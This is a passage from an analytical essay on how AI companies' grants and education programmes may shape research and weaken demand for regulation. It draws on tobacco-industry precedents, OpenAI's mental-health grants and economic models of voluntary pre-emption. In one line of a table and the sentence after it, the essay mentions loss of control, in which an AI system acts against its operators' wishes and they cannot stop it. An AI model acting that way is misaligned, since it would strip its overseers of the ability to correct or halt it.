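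Gnewuch and Ruas sorted about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences into those with industry funding, those with public or nonprofit funding and those with none, based on the acknowledgements, where researchers thank their funders. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and ten for unfunded papers.

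They also report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding. That comparison is misleading because the threshold for "highly cited" was each group's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers in the group have at least *h* citations each. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify, while a paper in the larger, publicly funded group needed 893. The medians are a better guide, and they still show a large difference.

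Industry money may not be the cause of that difference. Companies may fund researchers who were already successful, and some heavily cited papers introduce widely used free tools, such as Meta's PyTorch. The study also finds little sign of a narrow agenda. Industry-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. But these fields are broad categories such as linguistics, so the data would not show whether industry-funded researchers avoid particular harms. Acknowledgements also omit gifts that researchers forget to mention and may omit free computing power. The data end in 2022, before most of today's AI companies were spending much.

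In 2025, Ilan Strauss and colleagues sorted by topic more than a thousand papers on AI safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six American universities. The companies' papers increasingly dealt with work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to follow its developers' intentions. The researchers found large gaps in research on problems that appear once people use a model, including persuasive and addictive features. The study cannot measure the effect of grants, because it compares what companies and universities publish. It also misses what companies learn about their users but keep private.

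Academic habits may account for some of these gaps. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about why so few studies in the field involve human subjects. The researchers mostly agreed that such studies were valuable, but said that they lacked time, money and access to participants. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value them less. Most of the sample came from people connected with one conference, so it may not represent the field. Still, a researcher who can test a model on a benchmark in an afternoon has an obvious reason to prefer that to following 500 patients for two years, even if no company pays her. (Whether good benchmark scores mean that a model is safer is a separate dispute.)

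Company money could correct this bias as well as worsen it. Following patients is expensive, and AI developers have plenty of money.

### OpenAI's grants for mental-health research

On 1 December 2025 OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply for grants to study AI and mental health. The money came from the company, not from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *AI and Mental Health Grant Program* (2025) offered $5,000 to $100,000 per project and up to $2 million in total. Researchers had less than three weeks to apply, and a panel of "internal researchers and experts" chose the winners. By late January the company had received more than 1,000 applications, according to an update to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). If every winner had received the maximum, $2 million would have paid for 20 projects, fewer than one in 50 of the applications.

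OpenAI suggested nine topics, including how people express distress in different cultures, whether existing safeguards recognize slang, and how a chatbot should talk to someone who is grieving. Most concern how to make a model respond better. One is what feels harmful to people with experience of mental illness, and another is where safety risks arise when therapists use AI. But none covers how often chatbots make a mental illness worse, or whether features that keep people talking contribute to it. Applicants could propose other topics, and the company said it was interested in risks as well as benefits, so the list is only mild evidence of a biased agenda. The titles of the winning projects would be better evidence.

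J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps, who study technology and human behaviour, called the programme "grantwashing". By this they mean small research grants that make a company look responsive while it withholds the data or resources that would produce answers. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, make several complaints:

- OpenAI announced the grants a week after its lawyers had argued in court that it was not to blame for the death by suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT.
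- The largest grant was less than a sixth of $642,918, the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024.
- OpenAI did not offer researchers records of how its systems work and how people use them, which would have helped them most.
- Small studies tend to give inconclusive results, which let a company say that the science is unsettled.
- Scientists who accept the money lose the trust of bereaved families, and courts and legislators may doubt their testimony.

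The timing is the weakest of these points. A grant programme can take months to prepare, and OpenAI faced so many accusations in 2025 that an announcement in almost any week would have come soon after one. The announcement may have been a response to the lawsuit, but the dates alone don't prove it.

Matias and Epps also claim that grantwashing "works every time". Their one earlier example is Meta, which gave $50,000 grants to six scientists studying Instagram in 2019 while, according to a recent court ruling, its leaders pressed internal researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability. The combination is damning, but it does not show that the grants delayed any law, so it is not evidence of political substitution.

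There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's programme. A grant of $50,000 can pay for interviews with people who have used a chatbot during a crisis, or for a collection of the slang that teenagers use about self-harm. OpenAI could quickly use the results in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Early findings can also help a researcher win a much larger public grant. The number of applications suggests that many researchers had no other funding for their ideas. To the extent that the grants make ChatGPT better at recognising distress, they substitute in practice for a rule requiring the same improvement.

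OpenAI later set aside $5 million for research on adolescents. This larger sum for a narrower subject partly addresses the complaint about the size of the funding.

### The sum, the source or the data?

If OpenAI had offered $650,000 for each mental-health project but still no data, researchers could have recruited patients through clinics, followed them for a year or two, and asked for their chat histories. Money can therefore make up for some of the missing records. But people who volunteer their conversations may differ from those who don't, and a study of a few hundred patients would probably miss rare events such as suicides.

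If a neutral charity had offered the same $2 million, bereaved families would have less reason to refuse to talk to the researchers, and a lawyer would find it harder to discredit those researchers in court. But the studies would be just as small, and OpenAI would still have the records.

If OpenAI had kept the grants small but given researchers secure access to anonymised records, a university could have used $100,000 to pay someone for a year to find out how often people in distress talk to ChatGPT for hours, and how its replies change as the conversation goes on. Without such records, nobody outside the company can answer these questions well, however large the grant. Researchers could use the records to decide what to investigate further, but the records alone would not prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because people who are already unwell may use it more.

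The lack of data is therefore the most serious objection for research into how common a problem is. The source of the money matters most in research that depends on the trust of families or courts, and the amount matters most in clinical studies. Critics who object only to the amount may get a larger programme that still leaves the main questions unanswered.

Larger sums can also make the source of funding more of a problem. Matias and Epps suggest that AI companies commit 3% to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, modeled on the Human Genome Project, which set aside a similar share for ethical and social research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, so Meta alone would owe between $1.3 billion and $2.2 billion a year. By comparison, the US government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation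 over the four years of the Biden administration. With company funding on this scale, whole university departments could come to depend on the companies they study.

Access to data can also bias research if the company decides what to share. In a project with the Center for Open Science, Meta agreed to give four research groups data on teenage users, but the researchers may not ask for the content those teenagers saw or shared, which Meta's own research had found to matter. In that research, content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. An AI developer would be imposing a similar limit if it told researchers how many messages a person sent but not what the chatbot replied.

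Researchers also have to trust that the data are complete. Academics in an earlier Meta project, Social Science One, waited almost two years for data and published several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identifiable political leanings were missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta left them out on purpose, but the researchers had no independent way to check the data.

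### Safeguards for company-funded research

No single rule would deal with all of these problems, because each affects a different stage of the research.

| Safeguard | Bias it reduces | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund with several donors | Dependence on one company | Interests that all the donors share |
| Outside selection of projects | The company's choice of questions and researchers | Questions that need company data |
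| Legal right of access to data | Gaps that only company records can fill | The cost of the research |
| Freedom to publish | Suppressed or softened results | Bias in which studies began |

A pooled fund works only if the donors want different things. Five tobacco companies paid for the Center for Indoor Air Research, and all five preferred studies of carpets to studies of smoke. A fund shared by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might pay for research into a fault in one company's chatbot more readily than research into whether all chatbots should have age limits. Adding public or charitable money would help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies may prefer to pay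 alone for trials of the drugs they are surest of, so the mixed funding may not have caused the difference.

The most direct remedy for biased research questions is to have outsiders choose what gets funded, which OpenAI's mental-health programme did not do. The company could have given the $2 million to a medical research charity and let it set the topics as well as choose the winners. Letting outsiders choose only the winners would not be enough, since the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World could have had a fair selection panel and still funded only research on harm reduction.

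The OpenAI Foundation will face the same choice on a larger scale. Taylor's announced plans for model safety and children's wellbeing are broader than the mental-health grants, and honest results from independent tests could embarrass OpenAI. But the announcement named no recipients, and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, is a co-founder of OpenAI. He may well choose good projects, but an outside panel would make it easier for others to trust the choices.

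A right to data would need a law, because a company that shares data voluntarily can stop when the results become awkward. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to give researchers some access, and in December 2025 European regulators were still deciding whether those rules would cover OpenAI. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent boards should decide who gets access, and that researchers should work in secure "clean rooms" from which they cannot copy personal data. Privacy is a real difficulty because conversations with a chatbot can be more intimate than public posts, though companies can also use it as an excuse to withhold data. Evaluators who work inside AI laboratories can avoid some of these obstacles, but they work on terms the laboratory has agreed to.

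Freedom to publish is the easiest safeguard to provide, since it takes only a sentence in the contract. In its call for proposals, OpenAI listed research papers among the results it hoped for and did not mention any right to approve them. The grant agreements would show whether it has that right, and OpenAI could publish a standard one. Researchers would also have to disclose their funding, because readers who don't know who paid for a study can't judge whether the other safeguards were needed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 people on Meta's list of grant and fellowship recipients, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. Some recipients may not have published anything relevant, so the gap doesn't prove concealment.

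## Education and jobs programmes as answers to harm

Company money can also influence how people understand a harm that everyone agrees exists. Suppose an employer replaces 300 bookkeepers with AI, and the AI's developer pays for a course in using chatbots at work. The course makes sense if the bookkeepers lack a skill that other local employers want, but it does little for them if the town has only 40 vacancies or if they need eight months' pay. Once it exists, the town council may discuss how many places the course should offer and forget to ask whether the employer owed the bookkeepers severance.

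Donors who pay for retraining treat job loss as a shortage of skills, and those who pay for lessons in "AI literacy" treat misuse as a shortage of knowledge among users, when a regulator might prefer to change the product. Either description may be partly right, and the lessons may be good. Such programmes substitute politically for accountability only if officials and voters accept the donor's description and lose interest in other remedies. Tobacco companies hoped for this when they paid for programmes to discourage teenagers from smoking.

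### What the tobacco companies measured

Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz analysed nearly 500 internal industry documents about these youth programmes. According to UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), they found no evidence that the programmes discussed nicotine addiction or identified other dangers of smoking. The programmes often presented smoking as a choice for adults. In one document, the Tobacco Institute hoped that this theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry".

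In a 1991 document, Philip Morris said it would judge its "youth initiatives" by whether legislators introduced and passed fewer restrictions on sales and marketing, and whether bills that favoured the industry became law. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute had asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes as a legislative tool. Landman, Ling and Glantz found no industry study of whether the programmes stopped anyone from smoking.

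Another Tobacco Institute paper from 1991 shows that the industry also wanted to influence what people thought caused youth smoking. In a fact sheet on youth prevention campaigns, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an opponent of the industry, quotes the paper's aim of reinforcing the belief that peer pressure, and not advertising, causes young people to smoke. That belief supports teaching children in school to say no rather than legal limits on advertising, which would have reduced the companies' sales.

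### "Think. Don't Smoke" and "truth"

Philip Morris ran a television campaign called "Think. Don't Smoke" from 1998 to 2002, in which confident teenagers explained why they had decided not to smoke. In February 2000 the American Legacy Foundation launched a rival campaign, "truth", which attacked the industry's marketing and described the long-term effects of smoking. One "truth" advertisement, "Body Bags", told viewers that the industry's product killed 1,200 people a day.

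Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to the truth*, compared the "truth" and Philip Morris campaigns using telephone surveys conducted before "truth" launched and ten months afterwards. The surveys reached 3,439 people aged 12 to 17 before the launch and 6,233 after it, plus several thousand young adults. By the second survey, 75% of the teenagers could describe at least one "truth" advertisement and 66% could describe one from Philip Morris, according to a companion report, *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002). Exposure to "truth" was associated with stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, while exposure to the Philip Morris advertisements generally was not. Teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were also more open to smoking.

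This does not prove that Philip Morris made anyone want a cigarette, since teenagers already curious about smoking may be more likely to notice advertisements about it. Slater, in *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, thinks this explanation less likely because the same method gave the opposite result for "truth". But that result was clear only for attitudes, and the link between seeing "truth" and intending not to smoke was statistically marginal.

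Stronger evidence comes from following the same teenagers over time. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) used surveys of the same 16,327 students in each year from 2000 to 2002. Among students who did not smoke at the start, those who often saw "truth" had 25% lower odds of taking up smoking than those who rarely saw it. Students who often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" had 76% higher odds of developing an intention to smoke soon, but were no more likely to start.

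The 76% figure makes the Philip Morris campaign look worse than the full results do. It concerns one of five measures of intention, and the other four showed no link. Only 6.6% of the students often saw the campaign. Among students at low risk of smoking, those who often saw it held somewhat stronger anti-smoking views on three questions. The study is therefore good evidence that the campaign failed to prevent smoking, but weaker evidence that it encouraged smoking.

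The evidence for "truth" also has gaps. The surveys had begun as an experiment that gave randomly chosen communities extra "truth" advertising, but smoking-related outcomes in those communities did not differ significantly from outcomes in the others. Davis and colleagues then compared individuals by how often they remembered seeing the campaign, which is a weaker test. A separate study of media markets, which Slater describes, attributed to "truth" about 1.6 percentage points of a 7.8-point fall in youth smoking between 2000 and 2002. Staff of the foundation that ran "truth" co-wrote several of these evaluations, including the 2002 comparison, so they had an interest in the result.

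Melanie Wakefield and colleagues measured how heavily the tobacco industry's smoking-prevention advertisements ran in each area, so their results did not depend on students remembering the advertisements. They found no sign that the advertisements aimed at young people reduced smoking. Among older students, heavier exposure to the advertisements aimed at parents was associated with more smoking.

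The basic message of "Think. Don't Smoke" may have been useful even though the campaign failed. In an experiment with 1,667 Californian students, also described by Slater, messages that taught students how to refuse a cigarette reduced their intention to smoke, while messages about the industry's marketing had no significant effect. An honest sponsor could have chosen the same theme as Philip Morris, but would have checked whether it worked.

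Tobacco companies also funded "truth", but they did not choose its message. The American Legacy Foundation, which ran the campaign, was created under the companies' 1998 legal settlement with 46 states, and its board included state officials and public health experts. Two campaigns are too few to show that control over the message explains their different results, since the advertisements also differed in style and quality.

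The comparison with AI developers is weak on motive, because nobody has published documents in which an AI developer judges a training programme by the legislation it prevents. Learning to use AI can also help a person earn more, whereas no training could have made cigarettes useful. But the tobacco documents suggest that if a court or legislature ever obtains AI developers' records, researchers should ask for those showing what the company measured when it decided whether to renew a programme.

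### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, opened the National Academy for AI Instruction with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reported that the $23 million partnership would give free training to more than 400,000 teachers over five years. That is about one in ten American teachers, at roughly $57 each.

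OpenAI promised $10 million of the total, with $8 million in direct funding and $2 million in kind as engineering support, computing access and technical guidance. The academy can spend the direct funding on its own staff and teaching materials, while the in-kind support mainly helps teachers who build or use AI tools.

Larger pledges are harder to divide into cash and donated products. In July 2025 Microsoft said its Elevate programme would give more than $4 billion in cash and technology to schools, colleges and nonprofits over five years. A month later Google promised $1 billion over three years for AI education at American universities, a sum that includes the value of free subscriptions to its paid AI tools. Like the credits OpenAI gives newsrooms, these subscriptions probably cost the donor less than their stated value. A donor could make the division clear by publishing how much cash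 it gives, the price of the products it gives away, and what those products cost it to supply.

The academy's target is a number of teachers trained, which is easy to measure but doesn't show whether the training improved lessons. Since the academy cannot train 400,000 teachers at once, it could choose at random which interested schools go first, then compare their pupils' progress with that of pupils in schools still waiting. A job-training programme with too many applicants could assign places by lottery and compare the winners' earnings with the losers' two years later. Either study would cost far less than the programme.

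The union's president, Randi Weingarten, argues that teachers should help decide how schools use AI. In remarks reported by Education International, she said AI held "tremendous promise but huge challenges" and that she wanted guardrails and "teachers in the driver's seat". Seeking that role is a reasonable strategy if AI will enter classrooms whatever the union does. Teachers who understand the tools can also criticise them better.

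Critics have objected to the secrecy around the union's partnerships. Microsoft was supposed to host "labor summits" in the winter of 2023–24. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a post on a blog about campus labour, found no public announcement from the union or Microsoft of what happened at them or who paid the expenses of the union leaders who attended. This omission does not prove that the union gave anything in return, but members need the information to judge the partnership.

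A more fundamental disagreement is over whether schools should use these products at all. In April 2026 more than 250 child-safety experts and groups called for a moratorium on AI in schools. Training teachers to use AI well cannot answer that demand, because it presupposes that they will use it. A teacher might finish the course and conclude that her pupils should do without the tools, but that is unlikely to count as a success for a programme meant to equip teachers to use AI.

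In September 2026, however, the academy signed a 30-page agreement with Microsoft on standards for AI products in schools, which comes closer to accountability than a course does (Education Week, 2026). School districts that adopt the agreement can cancel contracts and seek damages if a company breaks the rules, according to Fortune (2026). If a district sued, the case would go to a judge whom Microsoft had not chosen. The agreement protects only the districts that sign it and covers only education products, so it would not protect a teenager who uses a chatbot at home.

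Weingarten called the agreement a first step and said the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state law. The union was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic over the same standards, and Anthropic said it was working with the union on them. So far, the union has continued to ask for binding rules while taking the companies' money. It might have asked for them earlier, or asked for stricter ones, without the partnership. Comparing its demands with those of teachers' unions that took no AI money would help test this.

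### Paying for skills, research or income

AI developers have treated job loss as more than a shortage of skills. Pollard and Grantham-Philips noted that Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects. Funding research makes sense if nobody knows which workers will lose their jobs, or when. But a company can also use research as a reason to wait, as it can with small mental-health studies when it wants to call the science unsettled. Anthropic could reduce that risk by saying in advance what level of job loss would lead it to shift from funding research to paying affected workers.

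In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. This treats the problem as one of ownership and income. A bookkeeper would receive money without having to retrain or prove that AI had taken her job. The fund is only a policy idea, and OpenAI has not promised to donate the money for it. If a government adopted it and required companies to contribute, it would be closer to a tax than to philanthropy.

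The OpenAI Foundation's plans leave room for either approach. Taylor said it was consulting unions, economists, small businesses and others on jobs, and promised "practical solutions" without choosing one. He was more specific about the community programmes, which are to help people understand AI, benefit from it and "adapt to the changes it brings". A union might reply that employers and developers could also adapt.

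### Five harms and their remedies

The last column of the table gives examples of measures that a regulator, legislature or court could impose if it had the legal power, but that a funder could not. Some of these measures would be unwise, and in several cases the funded remedy would still be useful alongside them.

| Harm | Funded remedy | Remedy an accountable body could impose |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Anthropic's $200 million for economic research; the OpenAI Foundation's jobs programme | Notice before mass layoffs; a levy on AI companies to support unemployment insurance |
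| Harm to young users | OpenAI Foundation money for research, evaluation and safeguards | Age limits; required responses to signs of crisis; damages for injured families |
| Misuse in biology | OpenAI Foundation money for detecting, preventing and limiting outbreaks | Compulsory tests before release; a ban on releasing a model that fails |
| Loss of control of advanced systems | OpenAI Foundation money for independent tests, standards and basic research | Outside inspection during training; power to halt training or use |
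| Creators' lost income | Arts grants, but no fund to replace lost earnings | Licence fees; disclosure of training data; damages for unlawful copying |

The remedies in the middle column mostly do not change the developer's own decisions. Better outbreak detection would save lives whether a disease arose naturally or was designed by someone using AI, so it partly substitutes for a safer model, though it would not prevent the misuse. Grants for independent tests come closest to affecting the product, particularly for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it.

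Inferring a motive from this pattern alone would be unfair. No charity can order a company to withdraw a product, so even a sincere donor's grants cannot include that remedy. But donors can fund groups that campaign for such powers, as Anthropic has done through its political giving.

Creators' lost income is the clearest omission. Taylor's announcement mentions "new tools for creativity" but includes no programme for illustrators, translators or musicians whose customers now use AI instead. The community fund's arts grants can help a theatre run its office but do not replace an illustrator's lost commissions.

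Creators have obtained far more through the courts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books. That is more than the OpenAI Foundation approved for all causes in eight months of 2026. The payment concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, so it did not compensate authors for competition from AI, and illustrators received nothing.

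Donors can have innocent reasons for giving more to address some harms than others. Laboratories and public health agencies already work on biosecurity and can use a grant quickly, and schools and unions can organise training. A donor who wanted to compensate illustrators would have to decide whose work had lost value, by how much, and whether AI was the cause.

Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the payments Anthropic is considering for displaced workers would raise the same problem. Unlike those workers, many creators have legal claims against the developers. A company that offered them money as charity might appear to admit that it owed them something, so its lawyers would probably advise against it. This would explain the gap even if no company planned to hide the harm, but it also means that a company may avoid funding a remedy in the cases where its own liability is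 in dispute.

### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is a $500 million, five-year fund that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, set up to make AI serve the public. It gives a rough idea of what donors other than AI developers might fund. In September 2026, it announced $10 million for community-led projects in education, work, and arts and culture (Humanity AI, 2026).

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools or mainly spread particular tools, the two kinds that AI companies most like to fund in schools. The fund offers $75,000 to $1 million for work such as an assembly of teachers that writes AI guidelines for schools, a campaign for enforceable workplace standards, or a challenge to AI surveillance of staff. It also aims to protect the work of artists and creators.

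Under these rules, a bookkeeper who loses her job to AI counts as someone who had no say in how her employer used it, but that description is also incomplete. A campaign for workplace standards may help other bookkeepers later, but it will not help her pay her rent, and she might well prefer a good course in a skill that employers want.

When a project depends on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to open ones, which anyone can download and run, over the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell. The Mozilla Foundation, one of Humanity AI's ten founders, owns a company that makes open-source software. There may be good public reasons for the preference, such as avoiding dependence on one supplier, but it puts applicants at a disadvantage if they find that a closed model works best.

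The sums are also unequal. Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year, while the OpenAI Foundation approved ten times that annual amount in eight months. The $10 million call would pay for only ten grants of the largest size, and OpenAI's community fund gave five times the call's total in its second round. A small nonprofit is therefore more likely to get funding for a project that helps people use AI than for one that challenges an employer's use of it.

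Neither approach guarantees that anyone will find out what works. Humanity AI's call for proposals excludes those that are primarily research and do not advance community leadership and action, so an economist who wanted to test whether AI courses help displaced bookkeepers find jobs would have to apply elsewhere. Anthropic's $200 million for economic research would be an obvious alternative.

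## Whether voluntary action weakens demand for regulation

A company that expects a law can sometimes avoid it by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require. Campaigning takes time and money, so if the company has already removed most of the harm, its opponents may decide that the rest is not worth a fight. Economists developed this idea, called pre-emption by voluntary action, to explain why companies reduce pollution before any law makes them. The theory is about reducing harm, not giving money away, but it helps to show what a gift would have to do to stop a law.

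### How a company can head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which a company first chooses how much harm to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to take on the work of organising, which might include forming a group, raising money and learning enough about the issue to lobby. If they do, a law follows that forces the company to cut more; otherwise, they get only the voluntary cut.

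Suppose a law would remove 10 units of harm from a chatbot, and citizens consider the effort of campaigning for it as bad as 4 units of harm. If the company does nothing, a campaign leaves citizens 6 units better off, so they organise. If the company removes 5 units first, the law would remove only 5 more, but that is still worth the effort. Once the company removes more than 6, the law would remove less than 4, and a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

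This can leave both sides better off. With the law, citizens gain 10 and spend 4, for a net gain of 6. With the voluntary cut, they gain slightly more than 6 and spend nothing. The company cuts about 6 units instead of 10 and avoids a political fight. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which self-regulation is a Pareto improvement, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

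How much the company must cut depends on how strong the threat is. If organising cost 1 unit, the company would have to remove just over 9. If it cost more than 10, nobody would organise, so the company could do nothing. If a campaign had a 50% chance of success, a cut of just over 2 would be enough, since half of the remaining 8 is 4. A company can therefore avoid a campaign with a smaller cut if it makes campaigns more expensive or less likely to succeed.

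Maxwell and colleagues also looked at releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases when the threat grew. This is good evidence that companies respond to the threat, but weaker evidence that their response prevented any laws. Companies in places with many conservationists may also have reduced releases to please customers and staff.

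The good result in the example depends on who is counted. Suppose the law would also remove 10 units of harm from children, who would take no part in the campaign and bear none of its cost. They would gain 10 from the law but only about 6 from the voluntary cut. AI products have users all over the world, most of whom could not campaign for an American law.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad that adds boycotts, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A two-year delay may be tolerable for a harm that builds up slowly, but it is much worse if a single catastrophe could happen in that time.

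### When the company gives money instead

Now suppose the company leaves the chatbot as it is and pays for youth clubs worth 7 units to the same citizens. If the gift has no conditions, it should not stop the campaign because, unlike a voluntary cut in harm, it does not reduce the benefit of a law. The law would still remove 10 units of harm and organising would still take 4 units of effort, so sensible citizens would keep the youth clubs and fight for the law as well.

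A gift can still stop the campaign if it changes one of the other numbers.

| What the company does | Citizens' expected gain from organising | Result | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 4 = 6 | Law | 0 |
| Cuts 6.1 units of harm | 3.9 − 4 = −0.1 | No campaign | 3.9 |
| Gives 7, with no conditions | 10 − 4 = 6 | Law | 0 |
| Gives 7, but will stop if a law passes | 10 − 7 − 4 = −1 | No campaign | 10 |
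| Funds the likely organisers, which raises the cost of a campaign to 11 | 10 − 11 = −1 | No campaign | 10 |
| Gives, and citizens come to believe that the law would remove only 3 units | 3 − 4 = −1 | No campaign | 10 |

In the last three cases the campaign stops and all the harm remains. The citizens who receive the conditional gift have made a reasonable bargain, since they gain 7 instead of the 6 they would have gained from a law. People who are harmed by the chatbot but never visit a youth club lose. When the gift works by occupying the organisers or misleading the public, even the recipients may lose, because a very small gift could be enough to stop the campaign.

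Charities that hope for money from Anthropic's fund or the OpenAI Foundation have a financial reason to worry about laws that would hurt either company, because that money depends on the value of the company's shares. If a strict law reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, its fund's planned $75 billion stake would lose $7.5 billion, and the board would be less likely to reach the point at which it may add more shares. The OpenAI Foundation's future grantees face the same kind of risk through its stake in OpenAI. AI developers have not publicly threatened to stop giving if Congress regulates them, but paying in shares has a similar effect.

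This reason is probably weak for most charities. A food bank hoping for a $300,000 grant would hardly notice a 10% fall in a fund of that size. Such a fall could matter more to a large organisation that expects regular grants, or to a legislator who wants the fund to pay displaced workers.

### Experiments on voluntary programmes

The best test of whether voluntary action reduces demand for laws comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how three groups that might demand regulation (voters, activists and government officials) responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to restrain their own behaviour. Audubon, the bird conservation organisation, helped recruit the activists.

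Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government regulation. The result for activists is the most surprising, because one might expect them to know when a company is offering too little. The result for officials may matter more in practice, because they can drop a proposal before the public hears of it.

Voluntary action may weaken demand for regulation by leading people to think that the private sector is already managing the problem. Dana and Nadler (2019) describe this possibility in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, with examples including cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. Voluntary action could also increase demand for regulation. If half the egg producers have already given up cages, legislators can see that a ban would not ruin the industry, and those producers may want the ban to apply to their competitors.

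The effect may be smaller outside an experiment. A survey participant can say they no longer want a law without consequence, and does not have to face colleagues who still want it. In a real dispute, critics would also attack the programme as inadequate. But a company can advertise its programme for years, while a participant in an experiment may think about it for only a few minutes.

Malhotra and colleagues tested self-regulation, not philanthropy. Their participants considered companies that were doing something about the harm in question. A donation to jazz clubs or medical research could weaken demand for regulation in the same way only if people treated it as progress on a problem it does not address. Some might, but the experiments provide no evidence that they do.

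The effects were also strongest when every company in the industry joined. This makes sense, because one careful company does not protect the public from its rivals. It suggests that a charitable pledge by a single AI developer is a poor way to prevent a law covering all of them. A joint promise by all leading developers to test their models would be more likely to persuade people that such a law is unnecessary.

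No one appears to have repeated this experiment with AI companies. In the closest study, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed people in seven countries using a conjoint experiment, which asks people to judge policies that differ in several ways so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Respondents generally preferred public governance to private self-regulation and put safety ahead of innovation.

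That is a bad sign for any company that hopes to replace a law with promises, but it does not settle whether promises weaken demand for the law. Someone can prefer a law to self-regulation and still stop campaigning for it once self-regulation begins. In the worked example, citizens would always choose the law over a voluntary cut if the law cost nothing to get, but they accept the cut because getting the law is expensive.

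Philanthropy might also weaken demand for regulation by making people trust AI more. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), high trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention, while people who trust the government are more likely to support regulation. But such survey results only show a correlation, and people may trust AI because it has been useful to them and oppose regulation for the same reason.

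Researchers could test these effects cheaply with a survey experiment like the one for arts grants, but with people randomly assigned to four groups. One group would hear about a developer's charitable pledge, another about a voluntary safety programme, a third about both and the last about neither. All four would then say whether the government should require safety tests. If 66% of the last group said yes, the researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points. They could repeat the survey with legislative staff, though it would be hard to find enough of them.

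### Polls before and after the pledges

Demand for AI regulation was high and rising before Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in early October, up from 60% the previous December. Only 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

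Other polls had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the last week of September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of surveyed voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

These figures measure support, but the pre-emption model depends on whether people care enough to pay for a campaign. The best available indicator is how many people want politicians to make AI a priority. Navigator Research found that the share who put it among their top five issues tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, though 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. A company might therefore discourage organised campaigns even if most people still told pollsters that they wanted a law.

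The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025, shortly before this rise began, so the pledge did not stop demand for regulation from growing. It might have slowed the growth, but there is no way to tell from these polls, because every American was exposed to the same pledge and the same year of AI news.

The effect of Anthropic's pledge is even harder to judge. Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California report in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) that 76% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. They surveyed 2,980 people in October but give only the month, so it is unclear whether people answered before or after 18 October. The 76% also cannot be read as a rise from Navigator's 66%, because the questions were different.

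No pollster appears to have asked the same question shortly before and after the pledge. Even two good polls would detect only a large effect. Labow gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for a poll of 2,140 adults. The margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4.1 points, so a fall of three points could easily be due to chance.

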